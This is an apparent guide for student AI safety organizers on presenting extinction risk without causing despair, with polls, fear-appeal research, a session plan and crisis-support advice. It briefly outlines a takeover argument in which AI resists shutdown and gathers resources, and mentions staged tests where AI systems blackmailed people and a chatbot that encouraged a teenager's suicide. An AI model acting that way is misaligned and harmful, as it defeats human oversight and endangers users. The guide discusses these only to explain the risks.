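# Presenting AI existential risk to students without causing despair or burnout

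## What students and safety workers report feeling

A university AI safety group is a club, usually run by student organizers, whose members study how advanced AI could do large-scale harm and what might prevent it. Most groups bring in new members through an intro fellowship, a course of weekly readings and small-group discussions that usually lasts six to ten weeks. A facilitator, often a student only a year or two ahead of the participants, leads each discussion group.

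The course centers on an argument about existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. According to this argument, companies are trying to build AI that exceeds humans at most tasks, and they are making fast progress. They train these systems instead of programming their behavior line by line, so they cannot yet specify or verify what goals a system ends up with. Gathering resources and preventing shutdown would help a system achieve almost any goal, including a wrong one. A system more capable than its overseers might succeed at both, and people would have no chance to correct the mistake. Skeptics dispute most of these steps, especially the claims that capable systems will have persistent goals of this kind and that a single failure would be irreversible.

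"Doom anxiety" is an informal term for any persistent fear of an AI catastrophe. It is not a diagnosis, and it covers states that need different responses. A student who finds the argument for AI existential risk convincing has some reason to be afraid, which makes their distress harder to classify than a fear of flying.

Some of what students feel is proportionate worry. The student is sad or frightened at times, more so after bad news, but sleeps, studies and enjoys things much as before. Accurate information and someone to talk to are probably enough. Catastrophizing means going beyond the evidence to treat the worst outcome as certain, or oneself as unable to cope with it. A student who hears that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and lives as though it were certain to, is catastrophizing. Believing that it could happen is not catastrophizing in itself, since some of the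 people building AI put the chance above one in ten.

Clinicians diagnose clinical anxiety and depression by the pattern and severity of symptoms more than by whether the feared event is realistic, so a student can have sound views about AI and still have either condition. The usual American criteria for generalized anxiety disorder require excessive, hard-to-control worry on most days for at least six months. Those for major depression require at least two weeks of low mood or lost interest, along with other symptoms such as disturbed sleep. For either diagnosis, the symptoms must cause significant distress or interfere with daily life.

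The World Health Organization defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. Its three dimensions are exhaustion, mental distance from one's job (or cynicism about it), and reduced professional effectiveness. The organization classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the term only to work. By this definition, a first-year student who dreads the future after two weeks of readings does not have burnout. An organizer who has run a group for two years on top of a degree may well have it, if "workplace" includes volunteering. A lighter load should help the organizer but may do little for the first-year.

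### What students have already heard

In late 2026, students are often already afraid before an organizer presents the topic. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Two days later, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced one of his posts, which showed 24.1 million views. Colleagues backed him within hours, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that more senior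 employees tend to be more worried. Paul Christiano, co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Critics replied that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favors them. VandeHei and Allen reported this criticism and called the warnings impossible to validate, but thought it reckless to ignore them. People who followed the debate on their phones saw the conclusion but little of the argument. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described a mother who stopped abruptly on the street while scrolling through the posts as she walked home from dropping her children off at school.

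Polls later that month found the fear widespread. In a Politico survey of over 2,000 American adults, about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Seventeen percent were "almost certain" that it could, and 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More respondents worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%).

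It is hard to tell how much of this the September warnings caused. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, described fears as surging over a single week, but the share of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* points to a slower change among liberals, whose concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives stayed at about 45%.

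Young people were already uneasy before September, mostly about things other than existential risk. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported rising concern in August, with jobs the leading worry. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) used the same Pew Research Center data and put the share who were more concerned than excited at 55%. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) found suspicion and fatalism about AI among 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, of whom 3% had lost a job to it and 24% knew someone affected. AI also added to troubles that students already had. *Despair over future fuels political anxiety for college students* (Ganun and Riccardi, 2026) describes two students at Michigan State University, an economics student who had not landed an internship in three years and a sophomore upset by the violence she saw on her phone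 every day.

An organizer can't assume that an anxious newcomer is anxious about extinction, and someone who tells a pollster they are very concerned may not be distressed.

### Students in their own words

None of these polls reports separate figures for members of university AI safety groups, so the evidence of how it feels to take the argument seriously at that age comes from personal accounts. In December 2025, a student about to turn 20 published an online essay about the experience. For months, the student wrote, seeing a leaf or a building could bring on tears because the world containing them might end. Everything felt extremely urgent but also hopeless, because one person's effect on the risk would probably round down to zero. The student had stopped going to lectures, worked to the point of incoherence and felt very lonely. But the essay also describes spending long hours with friends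 and feeling lucky to be alive at such a moment.

One passage directly relevant to organizers describes a talk the student gave to freshmen. The student showed them graphs of AI progress and asked them to extrapolate, and a stunned silence followed. The student worried about having frightened them without many good solutions to offer, and about whether any good ones were left.

The younger people who replied had taken the same ideas in quite different ways:

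- A 15-year-old wondered whether to prepare for exams that might not matter in five years.
- A 21-year-old computer science student had spent much of the previous semester in a depressive cycle, in a college town where nobody they knew took the subject seriously.
- A 24-year-old recalled nearly a year of burnout and weeping at night after reading a famously bleak essay on AI at 21. This person now works on AI safety and is much calmer.
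- Another reader about to turn 20 felt some nerves but mostly gladness at being alive now.

Loneliness runs through many of these accounts, often because friends, family or professors do not share the worry.

People who feel fine have little reason to write such comments, so we can't tell from the thread how common these feelings are. It is also unclear how much of the misery came from AI. One commenter mentioned a breakup, another the ordinary gloom of being young, and the essay's author suspected that things unrelated to AI played a part. The author also said that the essay sounded more burnt-out than intended and that most days were happy. Similarly, a student who says something alarming in a discussion group may be accurately describing a bad month, but that may not reflect how they are now.

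### A survey of people who work on these risks

Some survey data exist for people already in the field. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, described his team's survey on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. The podcast's host, Rodriguez, puts the total at about 80 in the episode summary. Respondents worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, including building up the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Most were between 25 and 45 and had under ten years in the field.

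Respondents picked the psychological difficulties they faced from a list, and the median respondent picked six. Difficulty switching off from work was the most common (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, a private fear of not being good enough for one's position (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%), and anxiety or worry (54%). Loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), and fear of death (22%) were less common. Just over half said their difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. However, very few appeared to have generalized anxiety disorder or major depression.

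The 80,000 Hours host found that combination surprising and asked whether the clinical questionnaires were missing something. Greenberg answered that people can struggle a good deal without having either disorder. That seems right, though the list probably inflates the contrast. People can tick a box for a problem much milder than a diagnosis requires, and a long list prompts them to recall troubles they would not have raised themselves. Respondents also interpreted "burnout" for themselves, as anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function, so the 59% does not measure burnout as the World Health Organization defines it.

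The sample has larger problems. People chose to take part, and those with distress to report may have been more likely to do so, which would raise the figures. Those who had already quit in distress were presumably harder to reach, which would lower them. Even with a random sample of 80, a figure like 54% would have a margin of error of about eleven percentage points either way, so the order of the middle items means little. The respondents were also mostly working adults spread over several causes, so 54% is not a reliable estimate of the share of an intro fellowship that is anxious about AI.

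Two observations from the same episode may apply to students better than the percentages do. The host had spoken to therapists who mostly treat people working on x-risk. They said some clients felt an early high at having learned something true and important, then entered a chronic low-grade state of emergency, with compulsive news-checking and a sense that they could not stop. If students follow that course, a new member's excitement in week three is a poor guide to how they will feel in week ten. Rodriguez also notes that starting concrete work sometimes made respondents less anxious, which fits the 24-year-old's story.

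### Ordinary job strain or a burden of its own

In August 2026, people in and around the field argued online over what Greenberg's figures mean. One participant had used a chatbot to find comparable numbers for early-career academics. These came from *Nature*'s surveys of PhD students and postdocs, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, and a few small samples.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
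|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had difficulty | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% had them frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% or 39%, depending on the study, had symptoms of a disorder |
| Low mood | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% to 27% had symptoms of a disorder |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over mental health |

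This participant thinks AI safety has largely reproduced a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers. The idea that people suffer because their work is uniquely important is partly true, but it is also flattering, which is a reason to distrust it. It also distracts from dull remedies that other professions have already tried.

The reply was that academics are miserable because of bad pay, too many PhDs and too few secure jobs. AI safety is comparatively well funded. If its workers are as miserable as academics without facing those pressures, there must be another cause, and the obvious candidate is spending so long thinking about catastrophe.

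That reply depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and many are not, which makes them much like postdocs. Another participant pointed to the number of people who move between three-month fellowships, short extensions and temporary grants. In one follow-up of 18 graduates from a leading training program, a third were doing independent research five months later and 17% were unemployed.

The table cannot answer the question because hardly any row uses the same measure for both groups. For example, "anxiety or worry" is a far lower bar than symptoms of a disorder. A fair test would give the same questionnaire to AI safety workers and to people whose work has nothing to do with catastrophe but who face similar pay, contract lengths and competition. Matching the groups on working hours could hide part of the burden, because someone who believes the world is at stake may work late for that reason.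 It would also help to compare colleagues within the field who have similar jobs but disagree about how likely or how near a catastrophe is.

Job strain is a less plausible explanation for students' distress. It can account for an exhausted organizer, but hardly for a 15-year-old who doubts there will be a college to go to. A few large groups could together run a simple, useful study of whether intro fellowships contribute. They would measure applicants' anxiety, mood and sleep before the fellowship, at the end and some months later, and compare them with applicants chosen by lottery to wait until the following term. If the fellowship itself does harm, participants should fare worse than those who waited, but if both are equally frightened, the fear probably came from somewhere else.

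## Planning and giving the first session

An organizer can plan the first session regardless of where a student's fear comes from. The first decision is whether to mention extinction at all.

### Whether to raise extinction

The case for starting with something other than existential risk comes mostly from campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages about AI that would move Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed them, four at a time, to 1,063 people, who picked the most and least compelling of each four. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers advise campaigners to begin with harms that people can picture in their own lives.

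This result is less relevant to a student group than it seems. Last place means only that people found the other themes more compelling, and among 18- to 24-year-olds existential risk came fourth of six. The test was about mobilizing people and did not record how the messages made them feel. A student group's job is instead to help people understand an argument well enough to accept or reject it.

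The opposing view is that people have a right to know. One advocate who had done public outreach on the subject argued in an online discussion that nobody regrets having heard about climate change in the 1990s, and that many people would be furious if someone had deliberately kept it from them. A talk on AI risk had caused this advocate some stress but had also led to meaningful work. The principle seems like the right standard for an organizer's duties, but the evidence for it is weak, because someone who found a vocation in the field is unlikely to regret hearing about it, and people who leave a talk frightened seldom tell the speaker.

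Both arguments assume that the organizer decides whether students hear the claim. Since the September 2026 warnings, most students have probably heard it already. If a session never mentions extinction, they may conclude that the group is hiding something, or that the subject is too awful to discuss. An organizer can still explain the reasoning, the objections and the work under way, which the headlines left out. So the session should cover extinction, but it doesn't have to open with it.

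An organizer can choose which topics to present first without hiding the group's main concern. One speaker who often addressed engineers began with the faults of current AI systems and found that listeners made the connection to extinction on their own. A reader objected that every young technology has faults, and that someone still has to explain why engineers would not fix these in time. That explanation requires the argument about capable systems with wrong goals, so a session that starts with present harms must eventually cover that argument. An organizer who advertises an evening on deepfakes and discusses extinction only with students who have already made friends in the group is concealing the main concern. Newcomers should be able to learn of it from the poster.

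Being vague about which risks a group covers also causes trouble later. Lucy and Josh, who founded a group at the University of British Columbia, welcomed every concern about AI but emphasized catastrophic risks. Members focused on extinction ended up outnumbered, and most of the others kept pulling the group toward present-day risks. The founders now advise new groups to decide early which risks to focus on.

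### How far one evening can move people

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had gathered beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

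Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times.

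Newcomers were more likely to raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. After about an hour, 60% of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject had raised it and none had lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

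Kestin and Soares read the added confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. It could also have come from a good speaker persuading people who did not yet know the counterarguments. There was no comparison group, the speaker helped write up the results, and people who have just heard a persuasive talk may feel some pressure to agree with it. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and all had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title.

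The survey had no question about emotion and nobody followed up with the newcomers, who may have gone home distressed, or relieved that someone was taking the matter seriously. Still, if an hour can shift beliefs this much, an organizer should pace the session for newcomers, who have the least background for putting a frightening claim in proportion. Career plans seem harder to shift than beliefs, since UBC's participants barely changed theirs over a term.

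### What research on frightening messages found

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behavior by describing a threat. Most of the research concerns health. A common account of how people respond is the extended parallel process model, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarizes in a study of college students. It works roughly like this:

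1. The listener judges the threat: how bad it is, and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, the listener judges efficacy. Does the recommended response work (response efficacy), and could I carry it out (self-efficacy)?
3. If efficacy seems high, the listener tries to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated.
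4. If efficacy seems low, the listener tries to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or playing the threat down.

On this account, a talk that convinces students they may all die but gives them nothing to do would probably lead many of them to step four.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) found that frightening messages worked less well without a statement about efficacy, but did not backfire on average. It pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Overall, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average person who got one ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not.

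Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison. Once students have understood the danger, a more vivid description probably adds nothing. The same paper tested three predictions from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, and found support for none of them. This matters because Trippenbach and colleagues use that theory to explain why extinction messages fail, though they concede that they have not tested it on AI.

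Critics doubt that the pooled effect is good evidence of what people do. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior. The results favored strong threats combined with high efficacy, by 0.31 standard deviations. A later review of 54 articles, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found better attitudes and intentions after fear appeals. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and its fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

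In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) found across 158 comparisons that fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended response works, but that telling people they could carry it out made no detectable difference. If that holds for AI, telling students "you can do this" will help less than describing what some piece of safety work has achieved.

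Climate change looks like a closer parallel than vaccines, but the evidence is thin. Tannenbaum and colleagues had 13 samples on environmental or social issues, and their estimate does not separate climate change from the rest. The average effect was 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45, so the true effect could be close to zero or fairly large.

Much of this may not apply to AI. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, whereas one student's letter or career barely changes the risk of an AI catastrophe, and nobody can promise that everyone's efforts together will be enough. An honest speaker can therefore say least about response efficacy, the part that seems to matter most. But a speaker can show that some work makes progress on a specific problem and that a student could contribute to it.

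Fear-appeal research also measured persuasion rather than distress. Only 71 of the 248 samples recorded how afraid people felt, usually just to check that the message was frightening. A talk that changed a student's mind but left them distressed for weeks would count as a success. The research gives organizers a reason to talk about what can be done, but it doesn't show that doing so prevents despair.

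### Choices to make beforehand

The invitation should say that the session covers the argument that AI could kill everyone, and the speaker should repeat this at the start and say that anyone may leave without explaining. This lets students choose whether to hear the argument, though no study shows that it reduces their distress. The warning probably doesn't make the argument much less persuasive. In one set of small experiments included in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis of fear appeals, a message worked about as well when the experimenters first warned listeners that it would frighten them.

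**I would build up from things AI systems have already done.** This advice is based on speakers' experience. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends listening first, using plain language and citing real incidents. Its examples include deepfake fraud, AI systems that blackmailed people, and a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide. The blackmail took place in staged tests, and a speaker should say so. I would leave the suicide out of a first session, since the speaker does not yet know the students.

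**The first session should give the range of expert opinion and the reasons for it.** *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) cites one researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and another who puts it at effectively zero. Field's survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of belief, with one group seeing AI as a tool that humans can switch off and the other expecting advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried experts knew the least about AI safety, but that is a poor reason to dismiss them, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about it. Only a tenth of those Field invited replied.

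Teachers should not use disagreement among experts to reassure students either. The disagreement shows that the question is open, and a student who hears "nobody knows, so don't worry" will notice that the conclusion does not follow.

**Organizers should pair each problem with work on it, and with the limits of that work.** For example, interpretability researchers study a system's internal computations to find out what goals it has learned, but so far they can explain only part of what a large model does. Some companies have agreed to let governments test their models, but these agreements are voluntary and can lapse. The health research on response efficacy supports this advice. Organizers should also check each term that their examples are still current. The Center for AI Safety page offers the US AI Safety Institute as a source of hope, but the government renamed the institute and changed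 its remit in 2025.

**Presenters can offer actions of different sizes, including none.** tcelferact, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement, used the site less because they found its pessimistic posts about AI so hard to read. They asked authors to consider "what action am I asking readers to take" and to have a good answer. Others replied that truth should come before the emotional climate. These aims conflict less than the replies suggest, since tcelferact said they opposed self-censorship and rejected a proposal to let users filter out bad news.

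If every fact comes with a task, first-years who do nothing may feel guilty. The presenter should therefore offer "go home and think about it" as one of the options, along with reading a skeptic, writing to a representative, joining the intro fellowship or trying a small project. The presenter should not suggest a career change in a first session.

**The first session should leave time to talk and should not end on the worst scenario.** *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* argues that people take a crisis seriously only if it seems plausible, grave and not inevitable. This is one writer's opinion, though it fits the research on efficacy. If the last slide shows everyone dead, students may remember the outcome as settled.

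### A 90-minute session

The plan below is partly based on the launch event that Lucy and Josh held at UBC, which drew over 50 people, but nobody has tested this version.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Food and names. The speaker says what the session covers, including extinction, and that people can step out at any time. |
| 10–20 | Students stand along a line from "agree" to "disagree" in response to two statements, and talk to whoever is nearby. |
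| 20–35 | The speaker describes two or three things AI systems have done, and what researchers know about why. |
| 35–45 | The speaker goes through the argument from these behaviors to extinction, pointing out the steps that skeptics reject. |
| 45–52 | Expert estimates, and why they differ so much. |
| 52–62 | Work on two of the problems already described, and where it falls short. |
| 62–80 | Groups of four or five talk, each with an organizer who mostly listens. |
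| 80–87 | Things to do next, starting with nothing. |
| 87–90 | The speaker says who is staying behind to chat, and when the group next meets. |

The frightening part takes ten minutes and ends by the session's halfway point. A student who arrives at minute 40 will hear the conclusion without the preparation, so someone should sit near the door and tell latecomers what they missed.

The line exercise worked well at UBC. Its statements included "I am hopeful about the development of AI" and "I feel burnt out trying to keep up with AI news." Students spread out along the line, talked with their neighbors for three minutes and then shared with the whole group if there was time. According to the founders, the exercise helped people connect quickly and showed them how others in the room felt, which could matter to a student who thinks nobody else is worried. The organizers had also scattered written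 discussion topics around the room for later, but these were less useful than they expected.

I would make two changes for a first session. Students should be free to stay seated, since standing at the far end of a line shows everyone how they feel. The statements should also not be about the probability of extinction, because newcomers may copy where the organizers stand.

### Two questions to prepare for

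Someone will almost certainly ask **"How likely is it?"** One possible answer:

> Nobody knows. In a big survey of AI researchers in 2023, the middle answer was 5% and the average was about 16%. A few well-known people say it's almost zero, and a few say it's nearly certain. Much of the disagreement is about whether advanced AI will have goals of its own, and whether we could stop it if it did. My own guess is around [your estimate], and I've changed it before. Even 5% would be far too high for something like this, but it would also mean we'd probably be fine.

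The survey figures come from Kestin and Soares, who compared them with their audience's answers. The figures are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the speaker should give the date. A speaker whose own estimate is far higher should say so when asked, because reciting only the 5% would be another way of hiding the group's real concern. A speaker whose estimate is above 50% has to cut the last clause, because they don't believe it.

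**"Is there any point in my degree?"** is harder, because it may be about extinction, jobs, money or a course the student already dislikes. It helps to ask what prompted the question before answering. Then perhaps:

> I think there is, though I can't promise you the job you had in mind will exist. If things move more slowly than people here expect, you'll be glad you finished. If they move fast and go well, you'll have spent a few years learning something, with friends around you. If they go badly, dropping out this term probably wouldn't have prevented it. You might still decide to change course, but I wouldn't decide tonight, and I'd talk to someone who knows your situation first.

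This answer works best for a student who is wondering whether to give up. It is less convincing for one who has an offer of other work, or who is taking on heavy debt for a career that AI is already changing. Those students need a longer conversation with an adviser, which the organizer can offer to help arrange.

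## Helping a student who is frightened or in despair

A student who asks whether a degree still has any point may have already stopped going to lectures. The organizer who finds this out is usually another student, who has their own exams and no clinical training. The organizer can still talk to the student privately, listen, agree on one next step and check in again. But they need to know beforehand when to refer the student to someone else.

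### When to get professional help at once

Talk of suicide or self-harm, signs of psychosis or mania, and inability to manage daily life are beyond an organizer's role. *Psychological first aid* (2011), a World Health Organization guide for people who help after disasters, says that anyone who may hurt themselves or others, or who is too upset to look after themselves, needs more advanced help immediately. It also tells helpers not to leave a severely distressed person alone.

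An organizer who suspects that a student is having suicidal thoughts should ask, "Are you thinking about suicide?" Studies show that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts or behavior, according to UNC School of Medicine's *How to Help Someone Who is Having Thoughts of Suicide*, though many people worry that it will plant the idea. Asking is the first step in *5 action steps for helping someone in emotional pain* (2024), from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). The others are to be there, help keep them safe, help them connect, and follow up. Keeping someone safe includes putting distance between them and anything they might use to kill themselves.

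In the US and Canada, anyone can call or text 988, and in the UK and Ireland the Samaritans answer on 116 123. If the danger is immediate, the organizer should call emergency services and stay with the student. The organizer should never promise to keep such a conversation secret.

Psychosis is harder to recognize in an AI safety group than elsewhere, because believing that the world may end soon is not a sign of it there. Clearer signs are hearing or seeing things that others don't, muddled thinking, or a conviction that a chatbot is sending the student personal instructions. North Dakota Health and Human Services' *What is Psychosis?* says that psychosis often begins in the teens or young adulthood, the age of most students in these groups. NIMH's *Understanding Psychosis* advises contacting a health care provider if such changes get worse or don't go away. An organizer can't tell early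 psychosis from the effects of a week without sleep, so they should call the campus counseling or health service the same day.

Mania can be mistaken for dedication. A student who sleeps three hours a night for days without feeling tired, talks very fast and spends their savings on an enormous plan needs the same call, even if the plan sounds impressive.

### The first conversation

Most frightened students are not in this kind of danger. For them, the WHO guide offers a simple routine that people without clinical training can use: look, listen, link.

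Looking means noticing changes in the student, such as losing sleep, checking AI news compulsively, avoiding friends, dropping coursework, or running down savings because they expect no future. A few bad days after alarming news are common. As an untested rule of thumb, several of these signs together, or one that lasts a couple of weeks, are reason enough to talk to the student.

The conversation should happen somewhere quiet and private. WHO advises helpers to ask what the person needs, allow silences and admit what they don't know. They shouldn't press for the story, tell the person how to feel or talk about their own troubles. Many organizers find it hard not to talk about their own troubles because they have been through the same fear and want to show that they understand, but one sentence about it is enough.

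A good early question is "Which part of it bothers you most?" The student may be most worried about extinction, or about a job or a younger sister. In *'I think I have AI anxiety'*, Blashki (2026), a doctor at the University of Melbourne, writes that his patients' anxiety usually eases once their worries become specific and actionable. If the student is too upset to talk, it can help to have them feel their feet on the floor, breathe slowly and name a few things they can see or hear.

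Linking means connecting the student with practical help and with people they trust. The organizer and student should agree on one step the student can take within a day or two, such as telling a roommate or booking a counseling appointment. They should also agree on when they will next speak, and the organizer has to keep to that time.

A student who can't stop reading might choose two or three sources of AI news and ignore the rest, as Greenberg suggests in *Advice for Living in A World Being Changed by AI*. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explained why constant checking keeps fear going, using the example of a friend who flies often but is still terrified of it. The friend studies the weather reports before every trip and cancels if they look doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe if he checks. The host objected that flying is safe and AI may not be, but reading every post about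 AI doesn't make the reader safer either.

Research on psychological first aid is encouraging but uneven. Wang, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *The Effectiveness and Implementation of Psychological First Aid as a Therapeutic Intervention*, reviewed about 20 studies and found that it reduced anxiety and helped people function, both immediately and in the medium term. The evidence that it reduces depression or post-traumatic stress was weaker. Two of the trials come fairly close to an organizer's situation:

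- 119 American college students watched a five-minute video of violence and injuries from an attack on civilians in Syria. Those who then received psychological first aid in a group were less anxious than those who had a group discussion, and the difference grew over the next half hour.
- 42 college students talked about a stressful event in their own lives to someone who was not a specialist. Half an hour later, those who had received psychological first aid were less anxious, by 0.82 standard deviations, than those whose listener had only acknowledged what they said. There was no such difference immediately afterwards.

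Neither trial followed the students beyond that half hour. *Effectiveness of psychological first aid in infectious disease pandemics*, an overview of three earlier reviews, found no evidence that the method reduced depression or insomnia. According to *A guide to selecting psychological interventions*, the method is meant to meet immediate needs and get people to further care, not to bring lasting relief.

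The guide is also an imperfect fit, because WHO wrote it for people who have just been through a crisis, whereas a student with doom anxiety dreads one that may never come. Of the five principles behind the method (safety, calm, connection, efficacy and hope), Wang and colleagues found hope the least developed in practice, yet it is the one a student in despair needs most. The routine is a sensible way to hold a first conversation, but it won't treat the student's anxiety or despair.

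### Why reassurance and debate tend to fail

Soon after the student essay on turning 20 appeared, Boaz Barak, a professor who also works on alignment at an AI company, published *You will be OK*, a reply to worried young readers. He argued that if there is some probability X of a catastrophe that you can't affect, it is best to concentrate on the 1 − X chance that it doesn't happen, as Americans and Russians did under the threat of nuclear war.

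The advice is reasonable, but several readers objected that nobody could honestly make the promise in the title. Barak added a note explaining that he meant a prediction and a working assumption, and that a longer title would have been more accurate. For one reader, the uncertainty that Barak kept acknowledging was the whole problem, because experts disagreed so widely that ordinary people had no idea what to prepare for. This reader would have appreciated the same kind words from a relative, but not from someone paid by a company building the technology.

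After several long replies, it became clear that Barak had been talking mainly about extinction and the reader about work and money. The exchange was much friendlier after that. Asking about this first would have made it much shorter.

An organizer who reassures a student that "it'll be fine" also contradicts the group's own teaching about AI risk. The student may conclude that the organizer either doesn't believe it or doesn't want to hear about the student's fear.

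The other common reply is to ask the student to weigh the evidence. This is a standard exercise in cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that sustain distress. For example, someone whose friend hasn't texted back may think the friend has stopped liking them. Listing the evidence for and against this often shows that it is unlikely, and the person feels better. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that the exercise is unhelpful for people who have already thought hard about existential risk. They have weighed the evidence and concluded that the danger is real, and asking them to do it again implies that they haven't.

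Going through a forecast step by step can help a student who has read only that one and taken it as settled. In *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?*, a short forum post, someone who often meets people new to the subject writes that some scenarios that frighten newcomers become catastrophic only if a great many things go wrong and people act against their usual incentives. Discussing those steps can show a student which fears deserve more attention than others. Greenberg also says that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident. That is useful to tell a student who is certain, but it won't help one who puts the chance at 40% and can't sleep.

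For that student, Greenberg has a better question, which he took from the psychologist David Burns: "If a dial controlled how much fear you feel, where would you set it?" Burns found that patients sometimes resist therapy because they think the therapist wants their fear at zero, which seems wrong to them. The podcast's host said she would turn hers far down but not off. The question lets a student want less fear without first giving up their view of AI.

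### An example

Suppose a second-year student stays behind after week three of the intro fellowship. She says she has been up until four most nights reading about AI, hasn't handed in any work for two weeks, and can't see why she should when everyone will be dead by 2030.

A poor reply would be: "Most researchers put it at about 5%, so you'll probably be fine. Honestly, what helped me was getting involved. Do you want to run our poster campaign?" The organizer means well, but has corrected her, reassured her and recruited her in three sentences, without finding out anything. A better one might be:

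> That sounds exhausting, and I'm glad you told me. I can't promise you it'll be all right, and I don't think it's silly to be scared of this. Do you want to sit somewhere quieter? I'd like to hear what the last two weeks have been like.

She says that the nights are worst, that she hasn't told anyone, and that there doesn't seem much point in anything. That last remark could mean several things, so the organizer asks:

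> When people feel that hopeless, they sometimes think about killing themselves. Are you thinking about suicide?

If she says yes, the organizer stays with her and they call a crisis line or the campus emergency service together. Suppose she says no, and seems relieved that someone asked. Two weeks of lost sleep and missed work are still too much for an organizer to handle alone, so the next step should be professional help:

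> I think you should talk to someone who's good at this, and they can really help with sleep. Could we book it now, while I'm here? I'll text you on Thursday to see how you're doing. If you ever want to go through where that 2030 date comes from, I'm happy to, but it doesn't have to be tonight.

She has taken one forecast as certain, so looking at the evidence may well help her. It will go better when she has slept.

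### How people who share the worry live with it

Students often ask organizers how they cope. Most advice specifically about living with AI risk comes from blogs and forums, where people describe what worked for them. Their advice varies a good deal.

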